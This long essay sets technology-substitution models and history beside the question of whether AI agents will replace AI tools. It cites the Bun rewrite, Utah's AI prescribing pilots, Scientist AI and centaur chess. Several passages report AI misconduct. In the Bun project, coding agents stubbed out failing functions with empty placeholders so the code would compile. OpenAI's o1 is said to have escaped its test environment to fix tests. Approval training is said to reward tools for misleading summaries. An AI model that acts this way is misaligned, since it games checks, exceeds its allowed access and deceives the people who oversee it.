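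The first two rows also show why early growth is a poor guide to the outcome. Suppose that x is established at a size of 1 and y is tiny. The growth rate of y is then 1 − b, which is 0.5 in both rows. The newcomer's growth curve looks the same at first, but in the first row it eventually takes the whole market and in the second the two technologies split it evenly. The outcomes differ because of a, the harm that the newcomer does to the established technology, which is hard to measure until the newcomer is large.

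### Ice, memory, cars and plywood

A new technology can increase sales of the one it competes with, as happened in the ice trade. In the early nineteenth century, workers cut ice from ponds in winter and stored it in insulated buildings for the summer. Ice-making machines came into use in the 1860s. Their ice cost far more than natural ice, so it sold mainly in hot places that natural ice could not easily reach. By 1879 there were 30 plants in the southern United States and five in California. Utterback and colleagues report that machine-made ice tripled sales of natural ice. Meatpackers and shippers could now depend on refrigeration all year, so they used more of it, and they bought natural ice whenever it was available because it was cheaper.

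Electric refrigerators eventually pushed both kinds of ice into small niches. A forecaster who had modelled only the two kinds of ice, however accurately, would have missed this.

Vacuum tube sales also grew rapidly for at least 15 years after transistors reached the market, although newspapers had announced the death of the tube when Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. Early transistors suited hearing aids and portable radios but had too little power for many other uses. If the contest between AI tools and agents follows this pattern, strong growth in tools will be weak evidence that they will last.

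Computer memory came closer to a straightforward replacement. In 1970, 26 established firms made magnetic core memory, and three technologies competed to replace it. By Utterback and colleagues' count, semiconductor memory had 13 makers, plated wire had eight and thin magnetic film had six. (IBM worked on all four technologies, so these numbers count some firms more than once.) Semiconductors won, but someone who correctly predicted in 1970 that core memory would be replaced would still have had to choose among three successors. The choices of new firms were a better clue than the total number of makers, because seven of the eight newcomers had chosen semiconductors, though with so few firms that could be luck.

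Hybrid cars are harder to classify. They contain both a petrol engine and an electric motor, so each hybrid sold adds to the use of both technologies. Petrol, hybrid and electric cars coexist for now, as in the first row of the table, but earlier hybrids, such as the first steamships, which also carried sails, and televisions that combined tubes with transistors, did not last. Nearly every large carmaker sells hybrids, while a few new firms make only battery-powered cars. Utterback and colleagues suspect that hybrids are mainly a way for established firms to defend their position. If so, the present mixture of cars is probably a stage on the way to replacement, though today's sales can't show whether it is.

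The most detailed evidence comes from building panels. Plywood needs large, straight trees, and by 1980 their price had risen by 60% in five years. Manufacturers make oriented strand board by pressing together layers of wood strands, which they can cut from smaller, cheaper trees. It turned out to be both stronger and less expensive than plywood. Erdem Yilmaz fitted the equations to ten-year stretches of sales data from 1964 to 2014 to estimate whether each effect was positive or negative.

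Plywood and strand board helped each other until about 1973. For most of the period from then until 1999, strand board gained from plywood's presence while plywood lost from strand board's. After that, each held the other back. But the relationship tended to become predatory when construction fell, and the two products seemed to help each other again when construction recovered. Utterback and colleagues warn that outside shocks may have caused the final competitive phase. The usual sequence they propose (symbiosis, then predator and prey, then competition) is still a hypothesis, because the relationship fluctuated so much and they studied only one industry.

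The results cast doubt on any forecast that treats the relationship between two technologies as constant. In *A Dynamic Model of Competition*, a thesis supervised by Utterback, Escobido (2009) suggests one reason the relationship changes. The model lets a and b depend on the size of each technology. For example, the 3.5-inch disk drive first served portable computers while the larger 5.25-inch drive served desktops, so both could grow. As the smaller drive improved, it began to take the cheaper end of the desktop market. Escobido worked out the mathematics but did not fit the model to data, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

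### What happened to coal?

Cesare Marchetti and others at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria extended Fisher and Pry's substitution model to several competitors at once and used it to forecast the world's energy supply. In their model, each energy source's share rises along an S-curve, levels off and then declines along another S-curve. The oldest source that is still growing takes whatever share remains.

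In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) examined about 300 cases and reported consistently good fits. In the best test, they fitted the curves to world data from 1900 to 1920 alone. The curves matched the energy mix for the next half-century, through a depression and a world war. At the end of that period, the error for natural gas was about 7%. The pattern was so regular that they suspected the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

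Marchetti's forecasts for the end of the century were much worse. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compare them with what happened:

| Source | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |

The model was wrong about coal because it assumes that once a source begins to decline, it keeps declining at a steady rate, but coal recovered. Devezas and colleagues cite the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who attributes the stable shares after the 1970s to events such as coal's worldwide resurgence, the troubles of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Nuclear power also contradicts the rule that once a source has a few per cent of the market, it is sure to win the rest. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) shows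 that nuclear power's share peaked and then fell, and projects that it will stay at 4% until 2050.

Modis, who works with S-curves professionally, concludes that Marchetti's picture is "unquestionably no longer valid". He dates the first deviations from it to the mid-1960s, a decade before Marchetti published it. He also recalls that Fisher and Pry had warned of "locked" market segments, where a substitution may stop before it is complete.

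Defenders of the model have regrouped energy sources so that the curves are regular again and the model fits. Devezas and colleagues combine oil with natural gas, since companies extract and transport them in similar ways, and count efficiency improvements as an additional energy source. If a fuel supplies 45% of energy and the economy gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy, they credit the fuel with 30% and efficiency with 15%. Modis combines oil with coal instead, because both pollute heavily.

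Each grouping has reasonable arguments behind it, but two incompatible groupings both fit well, which suggests that a good fit is fairly easy to get by regrouping. AI forecasters have the same freedom when they decide whether agents and tools count as one path or two. A better test is whether the new curves make accurate predictions. Modis forecast that the world would use slightly less coal and oil in 2025 than in 2022. KPMG's *The 75th edition of the Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that every major energy source instead reached an all-time high in 2025, for the second year in a row.

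### Were the new sources only additions?

A fuel's market share can fall while its use rises. If its share halves while total energy use triples, people burn 50% more of it. In *More and More and More* (2024), the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz builds on this point to argue that the world has never gone through an energy transition in which it gave up an old source. People added coal to wood and oil to coal, and the new source often raised demand for the old one. Coal mines, for instance, needed enormous amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels.

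Recent data mostly support Fressoz's claim about the total. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), renewables were the largest source of growth in energy supply in 2025, for the first time outside a recession. But oil and natural gas together still added more. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the increases at 3.3 exajoules for renewables, 2.5 for oil and 2.4 for natural gas. An old technology that has lost ground can also serve as a reserve. Mining Weekly's *Global coal demand forecast to rise by 1.2% in 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects coal demand to reach a record 8.94 billion tonnes in 2026. War has disrupted oil and gas shipments from the Middle East, so countries with idle coal plants are running them more.

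Fossil fuels still made up 86.2% of world energy supply in 2025, a record low. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) argues that this figure exaggerates their importance. The figure counts all the energy in the fuel, including the large part that engines and power stations lose as heat.

In electricity generation, however, renewables do seem to be replacing coal. Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026) puts renewables at 34% of the world's electricity and coal at 33%, the first time since 1919 that coal has had the smaller share. The amount of electricity generated from coal also fell, by about 0.5% according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Total coal use still rose in 2025, presumably because people used more of it for other purposes.

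Both views can therefore be right, because a technology can lose one use to a competitor and still grow overall. Gas lamps replaced kerosene lamps, but kerosene then gained a large new market as motor fuel. When electric light replaced gas light, gas gained larger markets in cooking and heating. A forecast that one technology will replace another needs to specify the use.

### Can an early lead keep out a better technology?

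When a = b = 1.5 in the equations, the two technologies are equally good, but only one survives. This is called lock-in, where an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, whatever its merits.

In his 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how one technology could replace its competitors. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning each new user makes them more attractive to the next user, for example because suppliers make more compatible products.

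Suppose two kinds of customer arrive in random order and in equal numbers. One kind values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other kind has the opposite preference. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At first, all customers choose their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 users, its extra popularity outweighs the two-point preference for B, so every new customer buys A and the lead keeps growing. Chance alone will eventually give one technology such a lead, on average after a little over 400 customers, but nobody can predict which one.

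Better technologies can lose in the same way. In the two equations, let a = 1.8 and b = 1.2, so that y harms x more than x harms y. From an even start, y takes the whole market. But if y starts at less than a quarter of x's size, x wins and y dies out. An investor could change the result by paying for y's growth until it passes that point. Similarly, Marchetti and colleagues observe that in energy, no technology can start from zero without outside money, and that the size of the first investment can speed up or delay everything afterwards.

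The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriter makers arranged the keys to prevent jams, typists learned the layout, and offices bought the machines that typists knew. David thought the rival Dvorak layout was better and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within days.

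Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy experiments, in which August Dvorak may have had a part, and pointed to a later government study that found no benefit from retraining. They also argued that if a better technology is worth the cost of switching, someone can make money by organizing the switch, perhaps by owning the technology and selling it cheaply to early users. Harmful lock-in should therefore be rare, because it requires people to pass up that profit.

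Liebowitz and Margolis's reply greatly weakens the keyboard example and weakens Arthur's argument somewhat less. An investor can profit from a switch to a better technology only by charging for its benefits. Many of the benefits of a safer technology go to people who never pay for it, so a technology that is better because it is safer could stay locked out even in a market that works as they describe.

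Neural networks probably do have increasing returns, since the chips, software and skills that developers built up for one model make the next one easier to build. Whether this has kept out a better technology is unknown. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) look for alternatives that developers abandoned on the way to today's generative AI, and warn against assuming that the present situation was inevitable. But an abandoned alternative may have been worse. Showing lock-in would require evidence that the alternative could have matched neural networks with similar investment, which is hard to get without making that investment.

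### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nearly all of this evidence measures sales, tonnage or energy use, but the capability claim about AI concerns which path supplies the ability to solve problems. A technology can sell very little and still do something that no other technology can. It can also have no sales until it suddenly works, as brain emulation might. Marchetti and colleagues say that their model cannot forecast the birth of a new technology. They had to take nuclear power's growth from construction plans, and they assumed that a hypothetical solar or fusion source would grow like the others. Substitution curves can therefore help forecast AI products that already compete, but they are almost no help with a path that has no product.

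The historical cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 new technologies each reach 5% of a market and 40 go on to take it over. A researcher who collects successful substitutions will study those 40 and find an S-curve nearly every time. The other 60 leave few records, so the cases can't be used to calculate a reliable percentage for how often one technology replaces another. Accounts of coexistence are biased in a similar way, because writers who want to show that competition is complicated choose complicated cases.

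The timing of past replacements may not apply to AI either. In Marchetti and colleagues' data, a new energy source took about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. Nakicenovic found that changes within road transport were much faster than the spread of roads and railways, which suggests that replacement is slow when it requires new infrastructure. In AI, a company can switch from one model to another in an afternoon if both run on the same data centres, but a path that needed new hardware or laboratories would take much longer to catch up.

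The biggest difference is that earlier technologies did not do research. Steamships, for example, did not design better steamships. In the equations above, a and b are constants. In Escobido's version they vary, but only with how large the technologies are. AI that does research could change a and b directly, for its own path or another.

Suppose two technologies, x and y, coexist at 0.67 each, with a = b = 0.5. If y's research makes y a much stronger rival and raises a to 1.5, y drives out x. If y's research instead mostly solves x's problems and lowers a to −0.5, x grows to 1.2 and y shrinks to 0.4. An AI system that was better at brain research than at AI research could, in principle, have the second effect. We can't tell from the historical record which effect is more likely, because no technology in it could have either.

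## Will AI agents replace AI tools?

Tools and agents come closer to being rival products than any other AI paths. Because both can run on the same trained model, agents could replace tools far faster than steamships replaced sailing ships. The debate over whether agents will replace tools began in 2012 as an argument about safety.

### One changed instruction

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticized a charity that worked on AI risk for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of the alternative, a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it.

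Karnofsky compared two programs, a tool and an agent, that both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other options that scored well, while the agent carries out the action. If calculating and acting are separate steps in the code, programmers can turn an agent into a tool by replacing one instruction. Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He also thought tools would be far safer, since nothing would lead a program that only scores and displays options to trick anyone.

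The premise that the steps are separable has held up well. A language model only produces text, and the software around it determines whether a person reads the text as advice or a computer runs it as a command. But programmers can turn a tool into an agent just as easily as the reverse, so although separability makes tools possible, it doesn't ensure that they will remain tools.

The premise about trickery is weaker. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, repeats Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. This could happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train a model on whether users approve of its suggestions, they reward persuasive summaries as well as accurate ones. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a recent book on AI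 risk, adds that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Karnofsky also had to assume that developers would be content with tools. Some people had told him that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the right response was to use security measures to stop the launch. That is a reasonable answer about what to do, but it gives no reason to doubt that teams would build agents.

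In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise.

### Two reasons to let the machine act

Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, including one hour to check the result, and an AI tool cuts the other nine hours to six minutes. The job now takes 1.1 hours, about a ninth of the original time. An even faster tool could save at most another six minutes, but removing the check would make the job another 11 times faster. As the AI improves, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Gwern points out that in high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving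 the algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

This argument assumes that the check adds little and that speed is valuable. Both are true of much office work, but a faster answer does very little for someone who has several weeks to choose a cancer treatment. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

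His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. For example, a system might have to find the point between 0 and 1 at which a label changes from "no" to "yes", to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, it needs about a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can test the middle of the remaining interval every time and needs only ten. In general, for a permitted error of ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random, but only to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself.

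Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only communicate. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show that an agent is better than a tool at the same price, or as safe.

A bigger problem is that Gwern uses "agency" too broadly. His examples include choosing which parts of an input to process, selecting training data, designing networks, and running experiments in the outside world. Only the last gives a system direct power over things people care about. A developer can let a program choose its own training examples and still sell the result as a tool. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect agent-like methods in training, but a weaker reason to expect products that act on their own.

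The argument is most convincing where a system can learn only by trying things. Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could recommend which data to collect and leave the collecting to people, perhaps with a few safe actions automated. That would work for the ten examples above, but not for a system that needed a million experiments.

### Could general ability come without a general agent?

K. Eric Drexler presents the third position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can increasingly do. Automated research would produce better AI services, including services that develop new ones. The technology as a whole would then improve recursively without any single system needing to rewrite itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Agents would be one class of product among many, and an all-purpose agent would arrive after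 other systems could already do most of what it offered.

Drexler can accept most of Gwern's claims about learning, since he considers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, compatible with his model. But he denies that the resulting ability has to belong to one autonomous system.

For this to work, separate services have to add up to general ability. So far, companies have partly done the opposite, selling one general model for translation, law and programming instead of a specialized system for each. But a general model can still do one limited job and stop. Drexler similarly argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a narrow task safely.

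His argument also requires human oversight to be compatible with fast progress. He argues that people can guide and monitor automated research from outside its central loop, without approving each step. He also expects competition to give companies and governments little reason to hand over strategic decisions, even if they delegate nearly everything else. This last premise seems the most doubtful over the long run, because a rival that delegates strategy might gain an advantage. But strategic decisions are few, so people lose less time by making them themselves.

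Drexler lists ways that services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he doesn't claim that services are safe. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that bears on all three positions. Bun runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that largely leaves memory management to the programmer. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Over 11 days in May 2026, he supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude as they rewrote the code.

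Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each new file, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed these, then worked through the failing tests.

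Some of the agents' mistakes would have been hard to predict. They disrupted one another's work by running commands that affected shared files. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. He usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

The project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He reports that 19 things that worked before are known to have broken in the new version, and that all have since been fixed. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source, but the new version is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

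A tool would have been much slower. The change added about a million lines, and a person carefully reviewing 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to approve them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on the AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. So Gwern's economic argument applies here. His argument about learning also gets some support, since the agents improved the code by running it and seeing what failed.

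The way Sumner organized the work looks more like Drexler's model. Each agent had a limited job, and Sumner monitored the process from outside. He decided whether to rewrite Bun, which language to use and when to accept the result.

This was also an unusually favourable case for agents. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could detect most failures before customers did. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs, so the agents replaced very little human work. Like the first machine-made ice, they met a demand that the older method could not easily meet.

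### Who signs the prescription?

Medicine has moved more slowly, partly because the law usually requires a licensed person to prescribe. Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) that Utah had authorized an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient answers questions and scans their face, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. The system offers only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

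The system starts as a tool and gains authority in stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the same stages with slightly different reviews. To advance, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

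These conditions suit acne creams better than riskier drugs. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of 500 patients would be seriously harmed. Another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, has a longer trial. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on 250 requests that a doctor checks in advance, then more than 99% on 1,000 that a doctor checks afterwards.

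Doctors have resisted some of this. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah still added more pilots, although Nolla worked with the board before launching its own. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such schemes make a doctor's review occasional instead of continuous. That description is fair, since the companies save doctors' time by having them review only occasionally.

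It is also unclear who is liable for a mistake. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic accepts liability for itself and its doctors, and that one of its doctors will remain the named prescriber even when the AI makes the decision. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Federal law is a separate obstacle. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which may treat Nolla's system as a medical device that needs approval.

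In its later stages, Nolla's system is an agent by Karnofsky's test because it carries out the action it selects. But it does one narrow job from a fixed list, much like one of Drexler's services. How much a system may do without permission doesn't depend on how wide its job is. Utah is letting the system do more without permission while keeping its job narrow, so agents could replace tools in thousands of narrow jobs without any system becoming a general agent.

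### What would keep powerful AI from acting?

Some researchers still want the most capable systems to remain tools. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Karnofsky proposed removing the instruction to act, but Bengio also wants to train the system to have no goals about what happens after it answers. If asked whether a drug is toxic, for example, it should give the same probability regardless of whether the answer will lead someone to approve the drug.

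Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million. The four big technology companies spent about 10,000 times as much per year on AI infrastructure. LawZero can test the idea with its funding, but it probably can't train a competitor to the largest models.

To replace agents, Scientist AI would need a performance advantage that buyers could see, such as much more reliable probabilities. It could recommend experiments, as Karnofsky suggested, but people or agents would have to run them.

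Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI alongside agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance was too high. It wouldn't have to outperform agents in this role, but it would have to avoid false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the system catches 90% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, it would stop 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to turn the system off unless the law or an insurer required the company to use it.

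Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, relies more directly on law. In *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination through limits on computing power, licensing and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. He would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of those three traits.

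Limits on computing power restrict how capable a model is, but do little to stop someone from turning a permitted model into an agent. They would also have to apply in every country that can train leading models, or a permissive country could take the business. Liability applies more directly to the choice between tools and agents, but it doesn't always favour tools. If agents make fewer expensive mistakes than people, a company that has to pay for mistakes may prefer agents, and Doctronic already says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Prescribing is easier to control than coding, because pharmacies can refuse a prescription that no authorized prescriber has issued, while no comparable check stops a coding agent from changing a company's own software.

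### How tools and agents feed each other

A language model that answers one question is a tool. It becomes the core of an agent when a programmer writes a loop that gives it a task, carries out its answer, returns the result and asks for the next step. Sumner's workflows were loops of this kind, with reviews built in. Improving the model's answers therefore improves the agent too. This technology coupling is much tighter than the one between brain emulation and neuromorphic AI.

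A tool's advice can also lead people to use agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a tool for the best plan that uses their resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The person must still approve the plan, but they may well do so if they trust the tool enough to ask for its advice.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if tools get very good at planning before anyone builds capable agents, the first capable agents will inherit all that skill at once. It therefore considers whether society should speed up the development of agents and slow down that of planning tools. The case for this depends on agents being inevitable and on early, weaker ones being safer to learn from. Slowing down planning tools would also mean giving up some of their benefits.

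Agents, in turn, increase the use of other software. The agents that rewrote Bun constantly ran its compiler and tests, and an agent designing a drug could send thousands of questions to a tool that predicts toxicity. Agents can also improve the tools they depend on. Claude Code runs on Bun, and according to Sumner, the Claude agents' rewrite of Bun made Claude Code start about 10% faster on Linux.

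An agent can also serve as a tool. Bun's developers now run a program that searches for bugs around the clock and sends them to Claude, which proposes repairs that people review before accepting. The agent does many steps alone, but the reviewer uses it as a tool because its final output is a suggestion.

### When does a human check pay for itself?

Whether agents replace tools in a particular use depends largely on whether it is worth having a person approve each action. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the share of errors that the person catches, C the cost of an error and R the cost of checking an action. Checking is worthwhile if p × d × C is greater than R. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary.

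| Use | p | d | C | Saved by each check | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in well-tested code | 5% | 50% | $200 | $5 | $50 |
| Prescribing acne cream | 4% | 50% | $100 | $2 | $20 |
| Setting the dose of a cancer drug | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Choosing which drug to develop | 30% | 20% | $10 million | $600,000 | $50,000 |

In the first two rows, a company saves money by letting the AI act, so agents are likely to replace tools there once the law permits it. The third row favors a tool, but an agent can still replace it if the AI's advice becomes very good. If the chance of a wrong dose falls from 1% to 0.1%, the check saves only $50 and no longer pays for itself. The check also stops paying for itself if doctors get used to good advice and catch fewer of the remaining errors, a loss of skill that Gwern compares to drivers following GPS directions.

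Under the formula, a company that isn't liable for its errors will treat C as close to zero and remove the check too early. Some errors cost far more than any company could pay, so neither liability nor the market would keep a person in charge of the decisions that risk them. The law would have to require a person there.

In some uses, people can't check each action. For example, a person can't approve trades that take microseconds, so firms have to rely on limits they set in advance. Agents have a strong advantage in such uses, even though mistakes can be very expensive.

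AI tools are most likely to last where the person wants an answer or a choice rather than a finished job. An agent that signs a contract doesn't help someone understand it, and a patient weighing a longer life against severe side effects can't delegate that preference. These uses of tools may grow along with agents. Sumner needed three hours of conversation with Claude before the agents could start, and someone has similar decisions to think through for each large project that agents make practical.

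## Do people working with AI keep an advantage over AI alone?

A doctor who uses AI may diagnose better than a doctor who doesn't, and the AI may do better still with no doctor involved. Suppose doctors working alone get 70% of cases right, an AI system gets 90%, and doctors using the system get 80%. The AI makes the doctors more accurate, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would use the AI alone. Most studies of AI at work compare people who have AI with people who don't, which measures how useful AI is to them. But whether augmentation lasts as a separate path depends on how a person with AI compares with the same AI working alone.

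### Licklider's interim

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), expected people working with computers to keep an advantage over computers alone, but only temporarily. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. Until then, he hoped for a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

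His case for the partnership came from recording his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for instance by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable units. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he could have worked at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. (He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.)

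Licklider also distinguished partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, some large control systems of his time in which operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Those operators were needed only until engineers automated the remaining tasks, whereas a partner contributes something the machine lacks. Many jobs that now combine people and AI could be of either kind, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

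### The centaurs' lead in chess

Chess has already gone through the interim that Licklider described. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. Freestyle tournaments later admitted any combination of people and programs, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. Two amateurs who were skilled with chess software won a large freestyle event in 2005, ahead of teams with grandmasters.

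*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 centaur performances from 2005 to 2008, when centaurs were at their peak, with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. It checks the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. The centaurs' lead depended on the measure. When performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, 85 of the best 100 were by centaurs. When they were ranked by the average size of errors, centaurs had slightly less than their proportional share of the top places, mainly because one series of computer matches was unusually accurate.

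Teams of people and chess programs, known as centaurs, lost their advantage over programs playing alone as the programs got stronger. An engine playing alone won a major freestyle event in 2017, and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, the first 126 games to finish in the world championship that began in 2022 were all draws. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a scoring system introduced in 2025 to separate the players again, which gives extra credit to a player who draws with more material on the board.

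A little algebra explains how a better program can make a good partner useless. Let e be the share of the AI's choices that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the person corrects, and w the share of the AI's right choices that the person replaces with wrong ones. The team beats the AI alone only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a person working with a chess AI corrects half of its errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the person helps as long as they spoil fewer than 12.5% of its right choices. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is about 1%, and if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit is one right choice in 2,000. The limit falls even if the person plays chess as well as before. In practice, the share of errors the person corrects probably falls too, because the errors that remain are the hardest to spot, and human skill can't rise to match without biological enhancement.

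The strongest correspondence players adapted by interfering very little with the engine. Jon Edwards, a recent world champion, told American Chess Magazine (2023) that players must give up favourite openings that the engine rates as inferior. He looked instead for positions with fixed pawns and long manoeuvres, even if the engine rated them as equal. This is a narrower skill than playing chess well. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Skill at working with an engine was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. So the best doctors or lawyers may not be the best at using AI.

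The lesson from chess seems strongest for work with a fixed goal and a clear score. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a player who won a major invitational in 1996, argues that if computers make correspondence chess irrelevant, other disciplines are probably not far behind. But chess limits how much a partner can add. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so once engines almost never lose, even an insightful partner can't help them win more. The goal in chess is also fixed, whereas a good part of a scientist's or manager's work is deciding what to aim for.

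### What controlled experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper combines 370 comparisons from these experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

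| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Although AI helped people, the human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. MIT Sloan quotes Thomas Malone as saying many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

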